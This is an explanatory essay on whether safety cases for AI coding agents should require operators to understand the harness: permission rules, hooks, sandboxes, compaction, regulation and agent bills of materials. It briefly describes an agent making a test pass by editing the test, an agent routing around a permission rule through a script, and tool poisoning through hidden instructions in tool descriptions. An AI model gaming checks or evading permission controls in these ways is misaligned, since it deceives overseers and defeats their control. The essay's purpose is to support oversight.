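# Whether Safety Cases Should Require Operators to Understand the Whole Agent System

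## What an agent is made of and what a safety case must show

An AI agent is a computer system that works on a task over many steps, such as reading files, running commands or searching the web, with little human input between steps. It has two parts, the model and the harness. The model is the trained neural network that produces the agent's text and decisions. The harness is everything else, including the ordinary software, written instructions and settings that turn the model's output into action. Engineers also call it the scaffold or the non-neural stack.

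A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have written them for nuclear plants and railways for decades, and AI developers have begun to write them too. Whoever drafts one for an agent has to decide what to say about its operators, the people responsible for configuring, supervising or stopping the agent once it is deployed. An operator can use an agent every day while knowing little about its harness. A comprehension requirement is a rule that a safety case must show that operators understand the harness.

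### One request, followed through the layers

Coding agents have the best-documented harnesses. The AI company Anthropic defines the parts of its coding agent this way: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

When a programmer types "fix this failing test", the harness adds far more text to those four words before it calls the model. All the text the model receives in that call is the context. Near the front are descriptions of the available tools and the system prompt, which is the standing instructions that the harness sends before any user request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what comes next in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent: a message about which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, optional instructions from configuration files, and a note of the current folder. The programmer's request comes last. Claude Code also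 loads project instructions from a file named CLAUDE.md and inserts further notes during the session, for example when a file changes on disk. Users sometimes notice only the effects of this added text. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes an agent that adds a co-author line to its commits because of a rule the user never wrote.

The harness then calls the model, which returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool. A tool is a function that reads or changes something outside the model. For a failing test, the first request will probably be to run the test suite. The model cannot run anything itself. It writes the request as text in a set format, and the harness reads the text and acts on it, so other software can intervene before the request takes effect.

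Hooks and permission rules apply at that point. A hook is code that the harness runs automatically at a set moment, such as before each tool call. A company might write one that rejects any command touching its payments folder. A permission rule is a setting, enforced by code, that allows a kind of action, blocks it, or requires a person's approval. Claude Code checks its rules in a fixed order (deny, then ask, then allow) and applies the first that matches, so the test command can run unattended while a deletion waits for approval. When a hook or rule refuses a call, the harness gives the model a rejection message in place of a result. The refusal stops only that action, and the model typically then tries another way to reach the same end or reports that it could not proceed.

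If nothing blocks the call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the context and calls the model again. In Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a request to fix the failing tests in one file takes four rounds. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the source file and the test file, then edits the source and reruns the tests, which pass. The fourth response contains no tool call, which ends the loop. A bigger job can chain dozens of calls.

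For bigger jobs, the main agent may also start a subagent, which is another model run with its own prompt and context. The main agent might use one to find every place where the program calls the broken function. In Claude Code, a subagent normally starts without the main conversation and returns only its final response. This keeps the main context short, but the main agent then works from a summary. An operator who doubts the summary has to check the subagent's part of the trace, which is the record of what the model received, wrote and did in one run.

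When a long session nears the model's limit on context length, the harness replaces older messages with a summary, a step known as compaction. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. If the programmer's first message included "don't change the tests themselves", the summary might omit it, and the agent could then make a test pass by editing the test. The same instruction in the project's main CLAUDE.md file would survive, because the harness rereads that file from disk. Both ways of giving the instruction work equally well in a short session, so an operator who has watched only short sessions would have no reason to prefer one.

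### Seven subsystems and a wide range of sizes

In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding agents and sorted what they found into seven subsystems. Their sample includes Claude Code and Codex, the open-source agents OpenHands, Aider, Hermes and OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately tiny research agent from Princeton and Stanford. Every agent's design reflects a choice about each of the seven subsystems, even if that choice is to leave one out.

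| Subsystem | What it does | A very small form | A very large form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | Alternates model calls with tool runs; applies the stopping conditions | mini-SWE-agent: a plain loop around one tool | OpenHands: a permanent log of every event, with tools running in parallel |
| Model integration | Assembles the prompt and handles the connection to the model's provider | mini-SWE-agent: one library call and one template | Hermes: five hand-built connection types and 29 provider profiles |
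| Tools | Define and carry out what the agent can do | mini-SWE-agent: a command line only | Claude Code: 43 tools, some of which load only on demand |
| Memory | Rations the context; keeps knowledge between sessions | mini-SWE-agent: a history that simply grows | Codex: a background agent that maintains long-term memory |
| Safety | Settles what runs, what needs approval and what is forbidden | mini-SWE-agent: limits on cost and steps | Codex: written rules, a model that reviews approvals, and operating-system isolation |
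| Orchestration | Starts and coordinates subagents | Aider: none | Claude Code: subagents that can start subagents |
| Extensibility | Lets users add hooks, plugins and other capabilities | mini-SWE-agent: replaceable Python components | Codex: plugins from a marketplace |

The seven subsystems in the table are less separate in a running system than they look. Codex has a reasoning setting named "ultra", which appears to belong to model integration. Barbaste and colleagues found that it also turns on automatic delegation to subagents, so an operator who picks it to get more reasoning also changes the orchestration. In OpenCode, a safety rule that denies all use of a tool also removes the tool from the model's prompt. An operator who studied each subsystem separately could still miss both effects.

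Harnesses differ enormously in size. According to its PyPI project description, *mini-swe-agent* runs the agent with about 100 lines of code, plus a little supporting code, and is "simple enough to understand at a glance". The whole project has some 5,000 lines by Barbaste and colleagues' count, and it relies on an outside library to reach the models. At the other end, Codex had about 1.1 million lines of code in July 2026. These counts are accurate only to an order of magnitude, but the gap is much wider than that. If an engineer could read and absorb 200 lines an hour, which is a generous assumption for unfamiliar code, the 100-line core would take half an hour, the whole small project 25 hours, and Codex 5,500 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work.

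The figures at both ends of the range need qualifying. Much of the code in a large harness has little to do with what the agent may do to the world. About three-fifths of OpenCode's non-test code consists of the terminal, web and desktop programs through which people use it, and Codex includes a voice feature. The part of Codex that could cause or prevent serious harm must be well under 1.1 million lines. Mini-SWE-agent is quick to read partly because it leaves out most of the checks that the failing-test request passed through. Its benchmark scores are in the same range as those of far larger systems, but its limits on cost and steps are not a full set of protections.

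### Why the harness and not the weights

A comprehension requirement that also covered the model would in practice rule out every agent. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts, and no engineer wrote them to a specification. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers discover a model's capabilities after training, and that safety arguments built on understanding each component cannot fully apply to it. Researchers have traced some of the mechanisms inside large models, but nobody can yet audit a model's weights as a programmer audits a program.

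A harness is different because people, or coding agents working for them, wrote it in programming languages and plain English, so someone can find, read and test a line that blocks a command. The reason to aim a comprehension requirement at the harness is that a person could, at least in principle, meet it.

The qualification "in principle" matters because some of the text never reaches the operator's machine, and some of the text that does may be out of use. Bolin explains that OpenAI's server supplies the system message at the top of the Codex prompt. When Codex compacts a conversation, the server also returns an encrypted item that the user cannot read. Barbaste and colleagues found prompt files in the Codex source that no code refers to, because Codex now takes its prompts from a catalogue that it refreshes from a server. Even a diligent reader could therefore study the wrong prompt.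 An operator needs to know about the effective configuration, meaning the prompts, tools, hooks, rules and settings in force in a given run.

The harness may also contain neural networks. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in a mode where a separate classifier model reviews most actions in place of a person. The classifier counts as part of the harness because it does not do the agent's work, but it is no more readable than the main model. An operator can read the surrounding code to learn when the classifier runs and what happens after it refuses an action. To learn which actions it will refuse, the operator has to test it, and testing gives only a rough answer.

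### Claims, argument and evidence

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how this changed regulation. With safety cases, the regulator sets the goal, and the organisation that builds or runs the system chooses how to meet it and argues that it has done so. This suits agents because a rule written for one harness would fit few others.

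A common way to set out a safety case has three elements. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as a test result. The argument is the reasoning that gets from the evidence to the claim. For the test-fixing agent, a fragment of an invented case might run:

- Claim: the agent cannot change the live website without a person's approval.
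- Argument: the only route to the live website is the deployment command, and a permission rule holds that command until a person approves it.
- Evidence: the permission rule as loaded on the machine in use, and the traces of 50 trial runs in which the agent attempted a deployment and the rule held it every time.

The claim is weakest at the words "the only route". Suppose a colleague has connected an outside program that gives the agent extra tools, including one that can publish pages. Bolin notes that Codex's built-in isolation covers only the harness's own command-line tool, and that tools from outside programs must enforce their own limits. The permission rule would still work and the 50 traces would still be genuine, but the claim would be false. The evidence would not reveal this, so someone would have to know which tools were connected and which protections applied to them. That person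 might be the operator, whoever wrote the case, or the assessor, who judges whether the case is good enough.

The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft showed how safety cases can decline into paperwork, and Habli and colleagues concede that robust evidence for their effectiveness is lacking. They still want an AI system's safety case to cover the whole system, including the ordinary software and the human operators, and they count meaningful human oversight among the controls that a case may rely on. A case that relies on people in this way has to show that they can do what it claims they will do.

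### What a control requirement is

A control is something that prevents or limits harm. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) distinguishes written instructions to the agent, which are only advisory, from permission rules, sandboxes and operating-system isolation, which software enforces. The two are easy to confuse. According to OpenCode's description of its editing tool, an edit will fail unless the agent has read the file first. Barbaste and colleagues found no code that tracks which files the agent has read, so an operator who relied on that description would be relying on a control that does not exist.

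A control requirement is a condition that must hold for people to be able to reliably direct, check and stop the agent. For example, a safety case might include the claim that an operator can stop the agent before it does lasting damage. In Claude Code, pressing the Escape key cancels the running tool call, and saved snapshots let the user undo the agent's file edits, but not changes to a remote database. The claim therefore holds only if someone is watching, knows about the key, and presses it before the agent does anything the snapshots can't reverse. Each of these conditions is a control requirement, and if any of them fails, so does the claim, however good the agent's record has been.

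If comprehension is a control requirement, an assessor would have to reject any claim that depends on operators' oversight when those operators do not understand the harness. This is stronger than saying that operators who understand their harness are better operators, which many people would agree with. On that weaker view, understanding is one more piece of evidence in a safety case's favour, and good test results or tight isolation could make up for a lack of it.

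The question is whether a safety case for an agent should have to show that its operators understand the whole harness before the case can rely on their control. The answer depends partly on what "understand" means, which could be anything from explaining every layer to predicting what the agent may do and being able to stop it. It also depends on whether complicated harnesses hide failures that a better-informed operator would catch, how much safety the extra layers add in exchange for being harder to understand, and whether anyone can meet such a requirement for a system with a million lines of code that changes from month to month.

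## Deciding who must understand what

An assessor can't check a requirement that operators understand the system unless it specifies which people it covers, what they must understand, and how well.

The permission rule in the invented safety case holds every deployment to the live website until a person approves it. A harness developer, probably at another company, wrote the code that compares commands with rules. An administrator at the deploying organisation wrote the rule and decided which outside programs to connect. A programmer supervising a session answers the approval request. An assessor, who may never have used the agent, has to decide whether the rule supports the claim. The administrator and the programmer are operators, but the developer is one only if the organisation builds its own harness.

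The developer knows the source code, the administrator knows, or ought to know, the effective configuration, and the programmer mostly knows the agent's behaviour from having watched it work. Knowledge of one is a poor guide to the others. Someone who knows that the rule-matching code is flawless still doesn't know whether a particular laptop has loaded the rule, and a month of good behaviour proves little if the agent never tried to deploy anything.

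Understanding an agent system can mean at least four abilities: reading its code or settings, predicting its behavior from them, diagnosing a failure, and intervening. A person may have one and lack the rest. The programmer can press Escape without knowing why the agent is acting as it is, and someone who has read all the code around Claude Code's classifier still can't predict its refusals. Diagnosis is usually the most demanding. If a page goes live without approval, somebody has to compare the trace with the configuration to find the outside program that let the agent publish it. Stopping the agent can't wait, but diagnosis normally can, so the programmer at the keyboard doesn't need to be able to diagnose the failure.

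### Four versions of the requirement

Different choices of people, object and ability produce four versions worth separating.

| Version | What the safety case must show | Evidence it would demand |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-stack | Each operator can explain every layer of the harness and how the layers interact | An individual examination of every operator on the effective configuration, repeated when the harness changes |
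| Team | Every layer, and every interface between layers, has a named person who can explain it | A register of names, a check of each person's explanation, and proof that operators can reach these people in time |
| Behavioural | Operators can predict what the agent may do and can stop it, without knowing its internals | Operators' predictions, scored on situations they have not seen before, and timed stopping drills |
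| Critical-parts | Full understanding covers the layers that can cause or prevent serious harm, and only those | An analysis that sorts the layers, an examination on the critical ones, and tests that the others cannot defeat them |

The whole-stack version is the easiest to state but would take by far the most work to meet. Each Codex operator would need years of reading before the first examination, and some of that reading would be outdated by the next release.

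The team version divides that labour by making a named person responsible for each of the seven subsystems. But the subsystems form 21 pairs, and any pair may have a hidden interaction. For example, the person responsible for model integration could accurately describe Codex's "ultra" setting as a reasoning setting without mentioning that it also starts subagents.

The words "may do" matter in the behavioural version because safety depends on operators knowing what the agent could do as well as what it will probably do. An operator might correctly predict that the agent will run the tests next, but they also need to know that it could publish a page through the outside program, even if it never has. Tests that score operators' predictions therefore need to cover more than routine sessions, or operators will pass without knowing what else the agent could do.

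The critical-parts version depends on identifying the critical parts correctly. Compaction, which can seem routine, becomes critical when a safety case relies on an instruction that the programmer typed at the start of a session, because compaction could drop that instruction. This version also doesn't specify who must understand the critical parts. An organisation could require every operator to understand all of them or divide them among a team.

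People who argue about comprehension requirements can easily have different requirements in mind. Someone who says "nobody can understand a million lines" is objecting to the whole-stack version, while someone who says "operators must know what could go wrong" is defending the behavioural one, and both can be right.

### The case for reading everything

Some of the people who most want to understand their agents have built harnesses that make this possible. In *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* (2025), the programmer Mario Zechner explains that he preferred Claude Code for most of his work until it grew too complicated for him. He says its system prompt and tools changed with every release, which changed the model's behaviour. He also complains that harnesses in general insert text into the context without showing it to the user. He calls a subagent "a black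 box within a black box", because the main agent decides what to tell it and the user cannot see the full conversation when something goes wrong.

Zechner's own agent, pi, has four tools, which read, write and edit files and run commands. Its system prompt and tool descriptions take up fewer than 1,000 tokens (word-sized pieces of text). He prints the whole prompt in his article, and by default the harness adds only the user's instruction files to it. Zechner still uses subagents for code review, and he concedes that he then sees all of the subagent's output but not all of its inner workings.

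"I want to inspect every aspect of my interactions with the model," he writes. He is asking to see what goes into the model and what comes out, which is much less than understanding every layer of code. Seeing these inputs and outputs is also separate from protection, since pi has no permission checks.

Zechner (2026) makes his complaint more specific in a later talk, *Building pi in a World of Slop*. According to the conference's write-up, he says OpenCode sometimes removes earlier tool results that the model still needs. It also reports programming errors to the model after every edit, when unfinished code is bound to contain some. He thinks both features can mislead the model, although they look helpful. In the same talk, he tells teams to read every line of critical code and says agents can handle less important work. He was talking about software that teams build with agents, but applying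 the same division to a harness would give the critical-parts version.

*Andrej Karpathy talks about "Claws"* (Willison, 2026) quotes a February 2026 post in which Karpathy, an AI researcher and a founding member of OpenAI, compared agents that run on a person's own computer and take instructions through messaging apps. He was uneasy about OpenClaw, the best known of them, but liked the look of NanoClaw because it was small. Its core of about 4,000 lines "fits into both my head and that of AI agents", so it felt manageable and auditable to him. He said this after what he called a quick skim, so he was judging that someone could audit NanoClaw, not reporting that he had done so.

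Gavriel Cohen, who wrote NanoClaw, treats the preference as a principle, and one heading in his *Don't trust AI agents* (2026) reads "Don't trust what you can't read". He counts about 400,000 lines of code in OpenClaw, with 53 configuration files and more than 70 outside software packages, and says that nobody has reviewed it all. NanoClaw has about 3,000 lines by his count, which he thinks a competent developer can review in an afternoon. He told Software Engineering Daily that users should review the code themselves and not assume it is fine because it is popular or because somebody else has looked. He told VentureBeat that a security team could use the afternoon to draw the whole system on a whiteboard and map the possible attacks. Drawing the system is a better test than reading the code because it shows whether the team can explain how the parts interact.

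Reading three thousand lines in an afternoon is optimistic. Over four hours, it would require reading 750 lines an hour, nearly four times the earlier estimate of 200, which was already generous. At 200 lines an hour, the reading would more plausibly take two working days, and OpenClaw would take about a year. Cohen's contrast therefore holds even if the reading rate is badly wrong.

Critics on the programmers' forum Hacker News objected to the line count. They argued that NanoClaw stays small by moving features into "skills", packages of instructions and sample code that a coding agent merges into the owner's copy, so an owner who wants everything OpenClaw offers would end up with a great deal of code too. Cohen replied on the forum that owners are meant to pick a few features and review each change, which they can manage because the total stays at two or three thousand lines. The relevant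 size is therefore that of each owner's own copy, plus the much larger Anthropic software beneath it. Once an owner accepts a change without reading it, they no longer fully understand their copy.

Zechner and Cohen each wrote, configured and supervised an agent for their own use, and Karpathy was choosing one for himself. When one person does all of that, meeting the whole-stack version takes a few days, and the person who spends that time also gets the benefit. Organisations divide the work. Cohen's company now builds and maintains NanoClaw installations for businesses that don't want to do it themselves. The people who can explain the code then work for the supplier, while the client's staff supervise the agent. That could satisfy the team version, but it would satisfy the whole-stack version only if the client's staff also read the code.

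### Does control depend on understanding?

None of the three sets out the reasoning as a formal argument, but it comes to something like this:

1. To control an agent, a person must be able to predict what it may do.
2. To predict what it may do, the person must understand the harness.
3. Hidden layers make that understanding impossible.

If all three premises hold, an operator who cannot see every layer does not control the agent.

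Cohen's own design shows that controlling an agent does not require predicting what it will do. He tells readers to treat the agent as if it were malicious and to restrict its access. Each NanoClaw agent runs in a container, an isolated environment that the operating system enforces, and can reach only the folders its owner has chosen to share. Somebody still has to predict what the container will do, but that is easier because a container is ordinary software with a fixed set of permissions.

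A barrier only prevents harm that has to cross it. As a Hacker News commenter pointed out, an agent in a container can still do a lot of damage if it has access to an email inbox. In the design that Cohen described to Software Engineering Daily, an owner can let the agent read email freely but require approval before it sends or deletes any. The person approving a message still has to predict what it will do once it is sent. So the premise is true of safety claims that rest on a person's judgement, but claims that rest on a barrier only require a person to understand the barrier, not the agent's plans.

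Operators need to understand a system well enough to predict what it will do. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on cockpit design, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), expects a crew to know what a system is doing and why, but says the crew "does not need to know the actual computer code". Pilots predict a system's behavior from its modes and limits. In the guidance's example, an autopilot's response to a newly selected mode can depend on the mode already active, so a pilot who had learned only what each button does would sometimes guess wrong. Similarly, an operator using Codex's "ultra" setting has to know its side effect but can leave the code behind it to someone else.

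An aircraft maker has to show that its equipment behaves predictably before any airline pilot relies on it, but nobody has shown this for a general-purpose agent. Operators of agents therefore depend more on experience, which misleads them when conditions change. For example, an operator who has seen an agent follow its early instructions may not expect it to lose one when compaction shortens its context. A one-sentence warning would prepare the operator for this, so operators do need to understand it, but not in depth.

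A deep understanding of the harness also does not guarantee good predictions. A person who has absorbed all 4,000 lines of NanoClaw's core knows what that code will do with a given request, but cannot tell from the code which requests the model will make.

Some layers of an agent system are hidden only because the screen does not show them. The reminders that Zechner objects to would appear in a complete trace, and a better display would largely answer his complaint. But no operator can read Codex's encrypted compaction item, so operators cannot fully understand a system that includes it.

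A hidden layer matters only if it changes something that the operator has to predict. Cockpit designers deliberately hide most of the software from pilots. Hardly anyone who uses a coding agent has studied the code that draws its text on the screen, and that ignorance is harmless. But if a system prompt changes without notice, the predictions that operators learned from last month's version may no longer hold. This is the most useful point in Zechner's complaint, and it applies to harnesses of any size.

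The argument therefore supports the narrower conclusion that when a safety claim relies on a person's judgement, that person must know about every mechanism that could make the judgement wrong, and what it does. This is roughly the behavioural version, plus some of the critical-parts version for barriers and for rare conditions such as compaction. Justifying the whole-stack version would require showing that operators who don't know the code make worse decisions, which is a factual question that can't be settled from these premises.

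### Trusting the people who read the code

Nobody reads all of a web browser either. Chromium, the open-source code beneath Google's Chrome, has more than 35 million lines, which would take one person nearly ninety years to read full-time at 200 lines an hour. Hospitals and banks use browsers built on it, and no one asks their staff to explain how it draws a page. Cohen raises the comparison himself and gives the usual answer, that people trust Google's review process. A sceptic may ask why a harness should need more than that.

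A review process can stand in for an operator's understanding, but the safety case then needs evidence for its claims about that process. An assessor would want to know who reviews each change, how many serious faults outsiders found after release, how quickly the developer fixed them, and whether the version under review is the one now running. The maker of a long-established browser can answer from years of records. Cohen charges that OpenClaw's developers wrote it in weeks without proper review. One Hacker News commenter calculated that the project had received a proposed change every nine minutes, on average, over its 96 days, and another noted that more than 5,000 were still open. If developers receive about 160 proposals a day and say they review their code, an assessor should want proof.

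Cohen also trusts processes to some extent. He told VentureBeat that developers who vet an outside package look at its popularity, its maintainers and whether it has a proper process. That is a sensible way to judge code they won't read, though popularity is the weakest of the three signs, as his later advice to users implies.

The browser comparison applies only to the code a vendor ships, which is what Google's reviewers can answer for. A harness customer also adds hooks, permission rules, project instructions and outside programs, and the vendor's reviewers cannot answer for those. The false claim in the invented safety case came from these additions. However good the vendor's process is, somebody on the customer's side has to understand the configuration.

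### What existing rules ask for

Lawmakers and regulators have already had to specify what people should understand about automated systems. Three of their texts are useful models, although the drafters had other machines in mind.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider must design the system so that its overseers can understand its relevant capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Overseers should also stay alert to the human tendency to rely too much on a machine. The understanding required is behavioural, since overseers must know what the system can and cannot do but don't have to explain its layers. An agent that fixes failing tests would probably fall outside the high-risk category, but the same agent would fall within it if used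 to rank job applications. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

The US aviation rule 14 CFR 25.1302 sets requirements for the design of equipment that flight crews use. According to the government's online edition, eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, any equipment behaviour relevant to the crew's tasks must be "predictable and unambiguous", and the design must let the crew intervene. The manufacturer has to show that trained crews can work safely with each system, both alone and in combination with the others. This too resembles the behavioural version, but a manufacturer cannot comply merely by training pilots to cope with a confusing machine. In its guidance, the FAA explains that regulators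 used to accept designs known to cause errors because they expected training or procedures to compensate, and that they now consider this approach often inappropriate. The FAA also warns against expecting design to remove every risk.

Requiring operators to understand the whole agent system could easily repeat the older mistake of expecting them to make up for design flaws. If a setting like "ultra" has a side effect that its name doesn't suggest, the vendor could rename it or show a warning. Testing every operator on the side effect would be a poor substitute, and an assessor who accepted it would be rewarding bad design.

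The third text, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), governs autonomous weapons but excludes cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons. It sets different standards for different people. The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", report the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Training must teach operators and commanders how the system's autonomy works and where it fails in realistic conditions, and senior officials check this before the weapon enters service. So far, these requirements are again the behavioural version, with somewhat more attention to how the system functions.

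The directive also sets a stricter requirement for a wider group, "relevant personnel", to whom the technology must be transparent and who must be able to audit and explain it. Paul Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, notes that this wording was new in 2023 and connects it with deep learning, whose systems are often hard to explain. The requirement comes close to the team version, since people other than the operator can hold the knowledge, but it does not require a named person for each layer or mention the interfaces between layers.

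The directive is also stricter than the other two about change. Approval of one weapon does not extend to a variant whose algorithms, mission or operating environment differ substantially, and later changes need new testing to show they have not weakened critical safety features. A safety case for an agent could borrow the directive's wording on personnel and its rule on changes, but the drafter would have to name the personnel and decide which of a harness's frequent updates count as substantial.

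## Listing everything the agent runs on

An organisation needs a list of an agent's parts before it can name a person for each one or decide which updates are substantial. Making that list takes some searching. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (Furgale, Klingler and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers often split an agent's source across prompt templates, tool definitions, configuration files and orchestration code. Users then add their own files. *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* (Zaninotto, 2026) counted the files that 246 open-source projects keep in Claude Code's settings folder. Many projects had none, but AutoGPT, one of the oldest agent projects, had 67.

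### The inventory, in order

1. Record the exact request that the harness sends to the model, at several points in a session.
2. List every prompt and instruction file, with its origin and version.
3. List every tool, and the server or plugin that supplies it.
4. List the hooks, the permission rules, the subagents' prompts and the permissions that each subagent inherits.
5. List the memory files, the settings that arrive from outside the machine, and the feature flags, which are switches that turn a function on or off without a new release.
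6. Name an owner for each item, meaning someone who can explain what it does and who approves changes to it.

The recording comes first because files on disk can mislead. For example, the Codex source includes unused prompt files, which a reader could mistake for prompts the agent runs on. One way to make the recording is to put a proxy, a small program that saves each request and passes it on, between the harness and the model. This is easy if the harness lets its user change the address it sends requests to. The documentation of one NanoClaw fork describes this setting as a way to connect other models.

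A single recorded request will not show everything the agent runs on. Barbaste and colleagues found that Claude Code, Codex and Hermes leave out some tool descriptions until the model searches for them. Claude Code can also wait to load a skill until the agent works with a matching file. An operator therefore needs to record a request from the start of a session, one from the middle of a real task, one from a subagent and one from just after compaction.

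Many prompts and instruction files have no version number, so the list can identify them by a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a single character. The search for these files has to include other products' folders. OpenCode, for example, also looks for skills where Claude Code keeps them, so it can pick up a skill that a programmer installed for Claude Code.

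The inventory should keep each tool's full description as well as its name, because the model reads the description. These descriptions can be long. In late 2025 Zechner measured a popular server for Playwright, a program that controls a web browser, and found that its 21 tools took up 13,700 tokens. A similar server for Chrome's developer tools used 18,000 tokens for 26 tools. Each server took up 7 to 9% of the context before the user had typed anything, and the Playwright descriptions alone were more than 13 times as long as the whole prompt and tool list of Zechner's own agent.

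These servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside programs, and their quality varies. *@skills* (2026) cites a study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers in which 66% had signs of poor code design and 5.5% were vulnerable to tool poisoning, where an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. A reviewer could not spot these problems from an inventory that recorded only the tools' names.

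Installing one plugin or skill can add many entries to the list. In Claude Code, a plugin can contain skills, subagents, hooks and MCP servers. Soldani adds that a plugin can start background processes and replace the main system prompt. In Codex, a skill can declare the MCP servers it depends on, and the harness installs them, in some setups without prompting the user. The entry for a plugin or skill should therefore include everything that came with it.

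Inherited permissions are easy to get wrong because harnesses handle them differently. Hermes never gives a subagent a tool that its parent lacks, and Codex passes on the parent's sandbox. An OpenCode subagent inherits only the rules that deny something, so a company that requires its main agent to ask before deploying has to write the same rule for its subagents. The Claude Code source that Barbaste and colleagues read suppresses permission prompts for subagents running in the background. Claude Code operators need to test whether an action that would normally trigger a prompt is refused in a background subagent or runs without approval.

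An inventory of one machine may not be accurate for another, because an agent's settings can come from several places at once. Codex combines settings from the company's device-management system, the host machine, a cloud service, the user, the project and the current session. Mistral's coding agent, Vibe, tests alternative prompts from a server, so two colleagues who installed the same release on the same day may be running different prompts.

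The owner of an item need not have written it. For a vendor's component, the owner might be an employee who follows the release notes and knows whom to call at the vendor. One person can own many items, but the owner must be a specific person rather than "the platform team", so that an operator with a problem at midnight has someone to call.

### Preferences, controls and boundaries

The list should also show what each item can enforce. Soldani classifies instructions in project files as preferences, permission rules as controls, and sandboxes as operating-system boundaries. The three differ in what happens when the model tries to do something forbidden.

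Suppose an agent must not change a company's payments folder, and the only protection is a line in an instruction file. The model receives that line as part of its input before it produces its next action. It will usually comply, but when it doesn't, nothing else stops the edit.

The harness checks each request to use the editing tool against the permission rule and refuses any that touches the folder, whatever is in the context. However, it can refuse only requests that match the rule. If the agent writes a short script that changes a file in the folder and then asks to run the script, the rule doesn't apply, because it covers only the editing tool.

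A sandbox that makes the folder read-only would still protect it. The operating system checks every attempt to write to the folder, whichever program makes it, and doesn't need to recognise the script.

A hook that rejects a command is a control, and one that adds a reminder to the context is a preference, even if an administrator wrote both in the same file.

It also matters who can switch an item off. A programmer may be able to relax a permission rule on their own machine, but according to Soldani, a user can't unset managed policy, which administrators set for everyone. A safety case that relies on a permission rule should therefore specify where the rule is kept and who can edit it.

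### Bills of materials

Software companies already keep similar inventories. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components with their versions and suppliers, so a company can quickly check whether it runs a package with a newly discovered fault. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, gives guidance on what an SBOM should contain.

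The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *Linee guida G7 12 maggio 2026 trasparenza componenti sistemi di IA* (2026), a voluntary guideline written in English despite its Italian title, extends the idea to AI systems. Its seven groups of entries cover the bill itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. An agent's tools would fit under infrastructure, and its permission rules would roughly fit under security. The guideline has no entry for a system prompt, a hook or a memory file. The working group considered an entry for how much an AI system may decide by itself and recognised that this matters for agents, but left it out, partly because countries may deal with autonomy in other ways.

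The guideline states that a bill of materials is not sufficient by itself and recommends connecting it to tools that look for vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports that Allan Friedman, who led CISA's SBOM work until July 2025, liked many of the groups but found many of them "hard to measure or even hard to define" consistently across organisations. Under the guideline, the person compiling the list writes "unknown" if a supplier gives no version. This practice is worth copying in any format, because a blank could just mean that nobody looked.

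*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an agent bill of materials that comes closer to what a safety case needs. It requires the system prompt's hash and origin, and the name and version of every tool. A hash of the starting memory is optional. Customers can't compute a hash of a closed model's weights, so the model's provider would issue a certificate tying the model's name to a specific version of its service, and customers would have to trust the provider that the certificate is accurate.

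The proposal is not yet a standard, and no software exists to produce such a bill. The bill includes each tool's permissions but has no entries for hooks, the permissions that subagents inherit, or feature flags. A company using it now would have to add those itself. The company should also keep the prompts as well as their hashes, since a hash can show that a text has changed but not how.

### What the operator cannot list

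Some entries will remain "unknown" because the operator has no way to find the information. Anthropic doesn't publish the source code of Claude Code, so Barbaste and colleagues worked from a copy that circulated in March 2026. They warn that the version Anthropic was shipping in July may differ. The Codex source is public, but the server catalogue that supplies its prompts also sets how tools work and which subagent functions each model gets. OpenAI can therefore change how a customer's agent behaves without the customer installing an update.

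Other parts don't exist yet when the operator makes the list. Since mid-2026 Claude Code has been able to write its own harness, which Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes as "custom-built for the task at hand". For a large job, such as moving 500 files to a new format, the model writes a script that starts and coordinates subagents, and Claude Code runs the script in the background. According to Soldani, one run can use up to a thousand subagents. No more than 16 can run at once, according to zby's *Ingest*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation.

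The script is ordinary code, and Anthropic says one reason to use a script is that it can be read and rerun. An operator can save it with the trace. But an inventory that an assessor approved last month can't include it, because each job has a different script. The inventory can include the constraints on every such script: the tools its subagents may use, the rules they inherit, the sandbox around them and the cap on their number.

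The NVIDIA framework that Furgale and colleagues describe defines an agent as a single Python class, so a reader can find its prompts, tools and stored state in one place. That should make the inventory much quicker to compile. But the inventory can still be incomplete, because during a run the model can write a new function and use it to start subagents that don't appear in the class.

### What lies under NanoClaw

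Sources differ even on the size of the readable part of NanoClaw, the small personal agent whose author wants every owner to read its code. VentureBeat and VirtusLab, a software company that analyzed the project on its blog, both give the core as about 500 lines. Cohen's own article gives about 3,000 and Karpathy's post about 4,000. againstentropy's *NanoClaw*, a technical walkthrough, gives 4,844.

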